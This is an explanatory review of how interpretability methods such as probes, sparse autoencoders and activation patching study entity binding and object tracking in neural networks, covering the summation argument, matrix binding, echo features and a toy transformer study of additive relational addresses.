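# How interpretability methods handle entity binding and object tracking in neural networks

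## What binding and tracking are, and the tools for studying them

To answer "Where does Bob live?" from the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", a neural network has to represent which city goes with which person. Recording which names occurred isn't enough, because the same four names occur in "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.", where the answer is Paris. This is an example of binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which entity when several of each are present. The entity and attribute can be a person and their city, a box and its contents, or a shape in a picture and its colour.

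Entity tracking means keeping that record correct as a text or scene changes it. If the passage continues, "Alice moves to Rome," Alice should no longer be paired with Paris, but Bob should still be paired with London. The word "Paris" is still in the text, so the network must use the newer city instead of the older one. It must also treat the Alice who moved as the Alice of the first sentence. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that an entity's identity cannot rest on its visible properties alone, using the example of the fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog.

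Networks also associate attributes with entities by recalling facts learned in training. A language model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" without any earlier text because training stored that fact in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) recounts how Meng and colleagues located factual associations of this kind in GPT models. But the pairing of this particular Alice with her city exists only in the context, so the network has to hold it in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. The weights contain the general procedure for pairing people with cities, but not this specific pair. Experimenters therefore tend to build test sentences from arbitrary combinations, because a correct answer about a famous landmark and its real city could come from the weights and so would not be evidence of binding.

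### How a transformer holds and moves information

Most experiments on language use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this machinery in terms that many interpretability researchers now use. The central term is the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have written there. The stream has hundreds of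 dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can write to separate sets of directions without interfering with each other. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Importantly for binding, the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens too, so the vector at "Paris" can carry information about Alice.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention layer has several parallel heads. A head multiplies the stream xᵢ at every position i by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how well they match, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one over j. The head then adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ to the stream at position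 i, where W_O is a fourth learned matrix. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. In the example, the last token of "Where does Bob live?" might produce a query that matches the key at "London", and the head would copy the city forward. Theories of binding differ over what such a query and key have in common, which could be the name Bob, second place in the list, or an arbitrary shared tag called a binding ID.

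In the usual autoregressive language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Alice lives in Paris", the vector at "Alice" therefore contains nothing about Paris, and the link between them has to form at "Paris" or later. Later text also can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so if the next sentence is "Alice moves to Rome", the vector at "Paris" stays the same. Any correction has to happen at later positions or through which positions the final query attends to.

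The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations, while a direction is any fixed weighted combination of coordinates. Researchers look for directions in the residual stream because its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept direction is one that a researcher takes to represent a single concept, such as "Paris" or "past tense".

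The linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are sums of concept directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Even without such counterexamples, binding would still need explaining, because a sum does not by itself record which of its terms belong together.

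### The tools, and what each can show

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's outputs from the numbers inside it. Five methods recur in the work on binding.

| Tool | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron labelling | Collects the inputs that activate a neuron most and names what they share | The neuron responds to that concept |
| Linear probe | Trains a linear classifier to read a given piece of information from activations | The information is present in a simple form |
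| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Trains a small network to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary | A list of candidate concepts, found without labels |
| Interchange intervention (also activation patching) | Replaces part of the activations on one input with those from another input | What that part controls |
| Ablation | Deletes a component or a direction | The output depends on it |

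Labelling individual neurons is difficult because networks can represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition causes interference and produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the concepts again by approximating an activation x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the dictionary usually holds many more directions d than x has dimensions, and nearly all the coefficients f are zero on any one input. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such direction represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model towards writing about the bridge.

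An accurate reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary is the right one. *Position* (2026), a position paper on causal claims, notes that work with SAEs assumes the dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also cites evaluations in which SAE directions did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out known information.

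A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher defines the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes distinguished white from black stones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent. So when a probe fails to find a binding, the network may still encode it in other terms. High accuracy can also mislead, because a probe may have memorised which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which assign labels to words at random. If a probe does nearly as well on these tasks, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the network encodes the concept.

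Interchange interventions and ablation change the computation itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple case from sound classification, in which researchers replace one module's activation with the activation saved from another recording and see how the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain" change. For the two cities, a researcher would run a model on the original text and on the version with the cities swapped, save the vector at some position and layer in the second run, and insert it at the same place in the first. If the answer to "Where does Bob live?" then changes from London to Paris, the inserted vector may control the pairing, or it may only contain the word "Paris". Much of the design of binding experiments is aimed at distinguishing these two explanations.

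*Position* lists three assumptions behind patching results: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a previously dormant parallel circuit, and the chosen measure of behaviour reflects the causal property in question. Heimersheim and Nanda, cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, advise treating a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not as a full account of the algorithm.

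Researchers still need interventions, because a model does not necessarily use the information that they can decode from it. Elazar and colleagues tested for use by locating a direction with a probe, removing it and measuring how much the model's performance changed. A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches when it examined counting in vision transformers, whose tokens each represent a region of an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens on the objects, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

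*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that ablating SAE features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped that output substantially more often than ablating equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe. If a probe can decode "Bob, London" from a vector, that is a reason to investigate the vector, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the model's answer depends on it.

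### Where the problem comes from

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt encountered the binding problem in perceptrons, early neural networks he designed as models of the brain. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he imagined a perceptron that had learned to report a figure's shape (triangle or square) and position (top or bottom). Given two figures at once, a network with only forward connections might produce any mixture of the trained responses. Rosenblatt predicted that feedback from the response units would make the network settle on one figure, describe it consistently and ignore the other. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995), the neuroscientist von der Malsburg reduced the problem to four neurons, for triangle, square, upper half and lower half. A further neuron that detects "square in the upper half" by checking that "square" and "upper half" are both active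 will also respond to a triangle above a square. Von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. He argued that giving every combination its own neuron does not work in general, because combinations multiply faster than neurons. He instead proposed, as he had in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), that neurons representing parts of the same object fire in synchrony. But the groups have to take turns, which limits how many the brain can express in a fraction of a second.

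Human perception shows signs of the same difficulty. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) had six people search cards of up to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, people had to use both colour and shape to identify it, and search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a scanning rate of about 60 milliseconds per item. When a single feature was enough (any blue letter, or an S), each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to finding the target. Treisman and Gelade concluded that perception registers features in parallel and that focused attention, moving from place to place, is the "glue" that joins them into objects. Without it, people sometimes see illusory conjunctions, such as one object's colour on another's shape. According to *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* (2024),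 how the joining works is still unresolved. Attention in a transformer differs in that its heads compare a query with the keys at all available positions at once.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the difficulty to argue against neural networks as models of thought. A network might represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by activating the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. It would then activate exactly the same features for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, remove this ambiguity, but the network then needs roughly as many primitive features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a system of symbols with real parts and wholes, but argued that the explanation would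 then lie in the symbols. They also assumed that a network's only memory is its connection weights, which isn't true of transformers, because attention can also use the activations at earlier positions.

Greff and colleagues restated the problem for deep learning with a red apple and a green pear, whose four features fit a green apple and a red pear equally well. They traced the failure to how networks route information. The architecture and weights fix the paths during training, which leaves the network little freedom to combine information as the context requires. Attention loosens this constraint because its weights Aᵢⱼ depend on the input, and Greff and colleagues counted self-attention among the mechanisms that can keep objects apart. They concluded in 2020 that existing networks could not bind flexibly. Current language models routinely answer questions like the one about Bob, and researchers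 now disagree about how they do it.

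## Why a list of active concepts does not say what belongs to what

Researchers who label neurons hope that each one stands for a single recognisable property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red, another only for left-facing curves and another only for dog snouts. Concept directions don't require this one-to-one match, because a direction can involve many neurons. A researcher could then describe the activation for a dog's head as a floppy ear plus short golden fur plus a snout, even if no single neuron stands for any of these properties.

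The activation is x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where each v is a concept direction of length one and each a is that concept's strength. To read off the strength of concept j, the researcher takes the dot product of x with vⱼ. The result is aⱼ plus interference from the other active concepts, each of which adds its own strength aᵢ times the dot product of vᵢ and vⱼ. The interference stays small if few concepts are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, so the method can work even when concepts outnumber dimensions. The method produces a list of concepts with a strength for each.

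### The weak and the strong claim

How much a list of active concepts explains depends on how much of the network consists of concept directions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is that some features are directions, and the strong form is that all or nearly all are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

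Smith also pointed out that work with SAEs often adds the assumption that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both this assumption and the strong claim were true, a large enough catalogue of concepts would completely describe the network. But a network could compute entirely with directions and still have some that match nothing in the input and only serve as internal bookkeeping, like the counter in a program's loop. A mark that links Bob to London could be such bookkeeping.

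Good evidence supports the weak claim. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 481 people on two image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, alongside nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images matched the first set. They consistently found the learned directions easier to recognise than the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Directions also account for much of models' behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examined 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. In many of them, adding up the effects of individual SAE features accounted for most of the variation in behaviour. Some variation was left over in all 57, but less for copying and subject–verb agreement than for CounterFact,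 a test of factual recall.

Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the strong claim if someone spelled it out, but argued that some research plans depend on it. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, wanted a way to list all of a model's features, partly for safety. Guaranteeing that such a list is complete requires the strong claim, though the weak one is enough to find an example of a represented concept.

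Lee and colleagues point out that the weak claim is also hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some" features. They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a given model, layer and dataset, and saying separately whether the network uses that feature. By this standard, evidence that "red" and "square" each have a direction does not show how the network represents that the square is the red object.

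### The summation argument

Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and circle with one coordinate each, and represents a scene by adding the vectors of the objects in it.

| Scene | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Red square and blue circle** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
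| **Blue square and red circle** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scenes have the same vector, (1,1,1,1). If later layers receive only this vector, they must produce the same output for both scenes, however complicated their computation. A better probe can't recover the pairing either, because the vector doesn't contain it.

The same ambiguity arises when concepts are arbitrary directions instead of single coordinates. A red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle both give red + blue + square + circle, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Adding more concepts, such as "large" and "small", doesn't help, because six active concepts can be paired in even more ways. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point about relations in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A duck vector plus a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara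 or the capybara on the duck.

Unequal strengths would avoid the problem. If the network represented the first object twice as strongly as the second, a red square followed by a blue circle would give (2,1,2,1), and a blue square followed by a red circle would give (1,2,2,1). But strength would then tag the object, and a researcher who took it to mean "how red" would misread it. Strength can also be confused with number, because two identical red squares add up to (2,0,2,0), the same vector as one red square at double strength. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists this difficulty with repeated objects as the "problem of two".

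Many standard tests do not expose the ambiguity. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) observed that most pattern-recognition benchmarks contain a single prominent object, so a network only has to ignore irrelevant detail. A list of properties is enough to describe a single object.

### A feature for every combination

One solution is to represent combinations directly. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Thorpe, that has a separate neuron for every pairing of colour and shape. With these conjunctive features, the first scene activates "red square" and "blue circle", and the second activates "blue square" and "red circle", so the list of active features shows which colour goes with which shape.

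Conjunctive features also make some later computations easier. Olah gives the example of a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. If each feature represents a colour-shape pair, positive weights on the two wanted pairs are enough. If colour and shape have separate features, no choice of weights works, because the scores for a black circle and a white triangle always add up to the same total as the scores for a black triangle and a white circle. Both totals contain the same four terms, so the two wanted objects can't both score above a threshold while the two unwanted ones score below it.

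The drawback of pair features is their number. For 1,000 entities and 100 attributes, a network needs 100,000 features to represent every pair, compared with 1,100 to represent each entity and attribute separately. That doesn't rule out pair features, because a network can store features in superposition. Olah notes that the number of features can even grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as long as the features rarely occur together and a non-linear step reads them out.

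Unseen pairs are a bigger problem. If a particular name and city never appeared together in training, the network had no chance to learn a feature for that pair, even if it learned one for each. Yet language models can answer questions about arbitrary new pairs. A network might construct the feature for a new pair from its two parts by some general rule, as in the tensor products that Smolensky proposed in 1990. In that case, the rule explains the binding, and researchers need to find it rather than a longer list of features.

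Conjunctive features also make objects hard to compare because, as Greff and colleagues argue, features specific to each object lack a common format. If different neurons represent "red square" and "red circle", the network has to learn separately that the objects share a colour. Training sometimes produces such codes anyway. Greff and colleagues cite Bowers and colleagues (2014), who found that recurrent networks trained to remember several objects at once developed localist representations, in which individual units stand for individual items.

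Binding concepts in pairs can also leave it unclear what belongs to what. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* gives the example of a network that binds "little" to "star" and "red" to "star" and then adds the results. The sum could represent either a little star and a red star or a single little red star. To separate these cases, the network needs something that identifies each individual star as well as its kind.

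It is hard to tell whether a network uses conjunctive features. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on the colour–shape code, because it could add up the red-square neuron, the red-circle neuron and so on, although the code has no feature for red. Smith describes the opposite error. Suppose a network really uses three colour directions and three shape directions. An SAE with spare capacity might learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape, instead of those six. The researcher would then find conjunctive features that the SAE created and the network does not use.

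### Marking order with matrices

A network can avoid the ambiguity without learning every pair if it transforms the vectors before adding them. To represent an ordered pair (x, y), it applies one fixed matrix to the first vector and a different one to the second:

r = Ax + By

This is additive matrix binding. Reversing the pair gives Ay + Bx, which is generally a different vector. In a small example with four coordinates, let "duck" be (1,0,0,0) and "capybara" be (0,1,0,0). Let A leave every vector unchanged, and let B swap the first two coordinates with the last two. If the first place in the pair is for the animal on top, the two scenes come out as follows:

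- Duck on capybara: (1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1) = (1,0,0,1)
- Capybara on duck: (0,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,0) = (0,1,1,0)

The dot product of r with A times the duck vector shows whether the duck is on top. It is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second. The dot product of r with B times the duck vector shows in the same way whether the duck is underneath.

Wattenberg and Viégas explain why this also works in large spaces where the matrices are random rotations. Rotating all the concept directions by A preserves the angles between them, so concepts in the first position interfere with each other no more than before. A random rotation in a high-dimensional space also makes almost every vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the directions Avᵢ and Bvⱼ hardly interfere either. But the space now holds twice as many directions, which makes the readings noisier. Longer lists need more matrices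 and add more noise.

The method also solves the problem of the coloured shapes. Matrix A is applied to one object's properties and matrix B to the other's. The vector for "red square, blue circle" minus the vector for "blue square, red circle" is then (A − B)(red − blue), which is zero only if both matrices map red − blue to the same vector. In effect, each matrix writes to its own slot. For the 1,100 concepts above, two slots need 2,200 directions rather than 100,000. The method also handles new pairs, since any concept can go into either slot.

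The network still needs a way to assign each object to a slot, which Greff and colleagues call a routing problem. Swapping the blue circle and the red square between slots changes the vector, even though the scene is the same. When slots are interchangeable, the network has to break the symmetry between them, or it may write the same object into each one. It could do this using order of mention in a text or location in an image.

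Additive matrix binding can also represent nested structures. Wattenberg and Viégas represent each parent in a tree as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its left and right children. The left child of the right child is therefore multiplied by M₂M₁, and the right child of the left child by M₁M₂. Matrix multiplication depends on order, so the two positions remain distinct.

Similarly, when an attention head copies information from one position to another, the product of its matrices W_V and W_O acts as B. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the analogy is inexact, because transformers contain non-linear steps, each head's matrix can carry only a small part of the information in a vector, and the matrices of different heads may not write to nearly perpendicular directions.

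The summation argument rules out describing several objects only with labels like "red", which don't indicate which object is red. It doesn't refute linear representation itself, because Ax + By is still a sum of directions. A defender of the strong claim can reply that the true features are "red, in the first object" and "red, in the second object". This is coherent, but a researcher would have to know how the two directions are related to recognise that both mean red.

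### Separate vectors at separate tokens

Transformers also have a simpler way to avoid mixing up objects' properties, because they don't add everything into one vector. In "a red square and a blue circle", attention can copy "red" into the vector at "square" and "blue" into the vector at "circle". Each vector then describes one object, so a plain sum of that object's features is enough. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* similarly observed that features in convolutional image networks respond only to a small region, so objects that are far apart don't interfere.

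The summation argument thus applies to a single vector that has to describe several objects, or to a list that pools the concepts from several vectors. Researchers often create such lists when they summarize their results. Suppose someone runs an SAE on every token of "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and reports that the features for Alice, Bob, Paris and London were active. The report would be the same if the cities were swapped. The model may still have represented who lives where, in which case only the summary is ambiguous.

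Keeping the vectors separate still leaves the question of how the model gets from Bob's name to the vector at "London" and not the one at "Paris". If the vector at "London" says only "city, London", nothing in it connects it to Bob. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several forms the connection could take:

- **A fixed relation.** One token's vector is approximately a linear function of the other's, tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b, with the same A and b for every pair that stands in that relation.
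- **A pointer.** One token carries a transformed copy of the other's position, so that its vector becomes tᵢ + Apⱼ, where pⱼ encodes position j.
- **A shared identifier.** A matrix extracts a tag from each vector, and two tokens belong together if their tags are nearly equal.

A fixed relation seems better suited to stored facts than to pairings that exist only in the context. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps of this kind tend to emerge for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. When a text introduces Alice and Bob for the first time, the model has no such training history for their pairings.

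A model might also store no record that Bob goes with London, and compute the connection only when attention compares the question with the earlier text. Smith argues more generally that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly, as when a chess program chooses a move because of a long search but no part of the program records the reason.

### Echo features

If networks bind by matrices, identifiers or products, that should affect tools that look for concept directions. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted several such effects, but described their arguments as conjectural because they were based on idealised models, and called for experiments to test them.

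If a pair is represented by rotating the second item's vector and adding it to the first, an SAE should learn each concept twice, once for each place in the pair. Suppose there are m concept directions, v₁ to vₘ, and vectors x and y each contain a random selection of them, each with probability 1/m, so about one per vector. An SAE trained on many examples of x should recover the m directions. If it is trained instead on z = x + Ay, where A is a random rotation, each z is a sparse sum drawn from 2m nearly perpendicular directions, so the SAE should find all 2m, v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give three copies of each concept.

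Someone reading this dictionary without knowing about A would see two unrelated features for "duck". A reader who knew the matrix could halve the list and tell which place each feature referred to. If a single linear transformation maps many features onto others with the same meaning, the duplicates probably come from binding. Wattenberg and Viégas pointed to a possible real case in a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues, whose SAE on attention outputs found many features for a predicted next token. These might pair with ordinary features for the same tokens, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that one matrix connects the two sets.

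### Directions that predict and directions that control

Duplicate directions could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with toxic text. Suppose one layer adds information about the previous token to each position:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxicity, a toxic word adds v to its own vector and Av to the vector of the next word. A probe trained on all kinds of tokens might learn the direction v + Av. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, when that token is always a harmless word like "the", would learn Av, because any toxicity in that token's vector comes from the word before. Each probe could be accurate on its own data.

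Suppose a researcher tries to make the model less toxic by subtracting Av from every vector. Whether this works depends on how later layers use the two directions. With invented numbers, say the tendency to produce a toxic word is 0.9 times the amount of v plus 0.1 times the amount of Av. A vector with one unit of each scores 1.0. Subtracting Av lowers the score only to 0.9, whereas subtracting v would lower it to 0.1. The most effective intervention would probably subtract different amounts of both, and the researcher would have to find those amounts by experiment because they can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

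More recent experiments clearly show that the gap exists, but they don't show that echo features cause it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, and so did the difference between their average activations. But adding that difference to the model's activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The difference was nearly perpendicular to a direction that produces refusals, with a cosine of −0.06.

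For output format, by contrast, one direction both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code-formatting marks and removed those marks every time it was added. Galeone and colleagues also found two directions that each detected invented entities almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. We would expect several directions for one distinction if these were echo features, but their own explanation is that a mechanism for copying the entity's name dominates the output. Most of their experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

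*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as a demand for JSON and a demand for plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering. An average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, reached 0.530, and none of the four accounted for the improvement alone. This fits the suggestion that control may require combining directions. But combining directions doesn't always fix poor steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, and none had a consistent effect on new questions, though its tests were small.

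Other explanations have nothing to do with binding. A probe can detect anything that correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe maps an activation to a number.

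Probes and steering vectors change differently when the units change. Suppose both are (1,1), and someone doubles the scale of the first coordinate while adjusting the later weights so that the network computes the same outputs. The steering vector becomes (2,1), while the probe must become (0.5,1) to give the same readings as before. The angle between them is now about 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). So a large angle between a probe and a steering vector is not enough to show that concepts are duplicated. Better evidence would be a matrix that maps one toxicity direction to the other and does the same for many unrelated concepts.

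### Relational information that a dictionary can miss

Wattenberg and Viégas also expected dictionary methods to miss some relational information entirely, and called this information "dark matter". One reason is that some combinations of concepts are rare. If a network binds by multiplying its concept vectors and compressing the result, m concepts give m² possible pair directions, or 1.21 million for 1,100 concepts. An SAE's training data might contain enough examples for it to learn "inspiring" and "architecture" separately but too few of "inspiring architecture" for it to learn the pair.

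Some real dictionaries contain features that look like combinations. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. Wattenberg and Viégas also saw some reason for optimism in this, because a method that could factor such features into their parts would make the dictionary smaller and easier to understand.

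Other relations may exist only between vectors. In BERT, an earlier language model, researchers could estimate how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree by applying a fixed linear map to the two words' vectors and measuring the squared distance between the results. An SAE that receives one vector at a time cannot compute that distance. Wattenberg and Viégas suggested training SAEs on the differences between token vectors to look for features that represent relations.

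Shared identifiers could be the hardest to find. For an identifier to work, the tags on Bob and London only have to be similar to each other and different from those on Alice and Paris. The tags could otherwise be effectively random, and the tag that links Bob to London in one text could link a box to its contents in another. A researcher who collected the inputs that most strongly activate a tag's direction would find nothing in common among them, even if the model used that direction for every answer.

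## What sparse autoencoders recover from a network that binds

Wattenberg and Viégas predicted from idealised models that SAEs would duplicate some concepts and miss some relations. One way to test this is to train a small transformer on a binding task, work out its mechanism by other methods, and see whether an SAE recovers the same parts.

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, they compute

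f = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b

where f is the list of coefficients, x̂ is the reconstruction, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most coefficients to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, call these latents, to distinguish them from the concepts that the network itself represents. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, often with an added penalty for using many latents. A variant named BatchTopK fixes the number instead. It keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of inputs, so that an average of k latents are active per input.

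### An address and a payload at every comma

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs on made-up facts. Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a query. A fact consists of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, as in "Bob lives-in London,". The query gives the relation before the entity, as in "lives-in Bob ?", so the model can't answer just by finding the same two-token sequence earlier in the prompt and copying what followed it. After 16 million training samples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

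*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the study's researchers, describes the circuit. Each layer has two heads, and in layer 0 both copy information to the comma that ends each fact. One head copies the second entity, the payload that the model will have to retrieve. The other copies the first entity and the relation, which together form an address for finding that payload. Before layer 0, a probe for the payload was right 1.13 per cent of the time, about chance for 100 possible entities. It was right every time on the payload head's output and never on the address head's output. Other probes identified the first entity, the relation and the pair perfectly from the address head's output. The address head also writes the queried entity and relation at the question mark.

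The model could have learned an arbitrary address for each of the 1,000 entity–relation pairs, which would make every address a conjunctive feature. To find out, the researchers averaged the address head's output over all occurrences of each pair and compared the averages with a sum:

address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

Here μ is the same for every pair, u depends only on the entity and v only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8 per cent of the variance among the averages, and the worst-fitting pair had a cosine of 0.992 with its prediction. Because the researchers averaged first, these figures don't cover differences between occurrences of the same pair. Large language models may also bind by addition, but *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the added vector is a tag that doesn't depend on the entity's content.

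A plain sum is enough here because the vector at each comma represents only one fact, so the parts of different facts don't get mixed up. Bob's address is linked to London because both are in the vector at the same comma.

Layer 1 compares the query at the question mark with the key at each comma. In both heads, the right comma had the highest dot product in every test prompt, exceeding the best wrong one by more than 100 on average. A head can make this selection by adding separate scores for the entity and the relation. Suppose each match adds one point. For "lives-in Bob ?", the fact about Bob's home scores 2, while facts about Bob's job or Alice's home score 1. If the model scales these scores up enough, the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the fact with 2 points. The head thus selects the right combination of entity and relation although no feature represents that combination.

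The researchers then tested whether the address controls the answer. They put an address that matched the query at the comma of a distractor fact. With two matching commas, the model no longer clearly favoured either payload. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the distractor's payload. The difference between the two answers' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the original to 24.49 in favour of the distractor. The patch can't have worked by inserting the new answer, because the address head's output contains no readable information about the payload.

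### What the dictionaries contained

The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents and k = 8 on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after layer 0, which contains both the address and the payload. The SAEs explained 99.9 per cent of the variance at the first site and 99.7 per cent at the second, and the reconstructions preserved the model's full accuracy on the task.

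For each item, such as a particular entity, the researchers picked the latent that identified it best and computed that latent's F1 score. F1 combines precision (how often the item is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the item is present). A latent scores 1 if it is active for every occurrence of the item and for nothing else. The last column below gives the expected score for a dictionary with exactly one latent for each entity, relation and payload.

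| Site | Item | Average best F1 | One latent per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 | 1 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 | 1 |
| Residual stream | Joint address | 0.195 | about 0.18 |

The joint address has the lowest F1 score, 0.195, although a linear probe decodes it perfectly from the same activations. This is not evidence against the SAE, because an additive address has no joint feature to find. In a dictionary with one latent per factor, the best latent for (Bob, lives in) would be the one for Bob, which is also active for Bob's other relations. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and ten equally common relations, that latent has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its F1 score is then 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18, which is close to the observed score.

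The probe's success doesn't imply a joint feature either. A linear probe for 1,000 addresses can score each one by adding an entity score to a relation score, and the correct address will get the highest total. So the comparison is between a single latent and a probe that may combine many directions.

The scores for entities and relations are better evidence that something went wrong, since an ideal dictionary would score 1 on both. An average F1 of 0.585 could mean that the best latent for Bob is active for only about four of his ten relations, or that it is active for Bob and for one or two other entities.

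The sparsity setting may explain part of this result. The address formula needs only two active latents, one for the entity and one for the relation, because the SAE's offset b can represent μ. The head may also encode a little information about position, which would need a few more latents. But the SAE used eight on average, and BatchTopK gives no reward for using fewer, so the SAE could spread an address over several partial latents.

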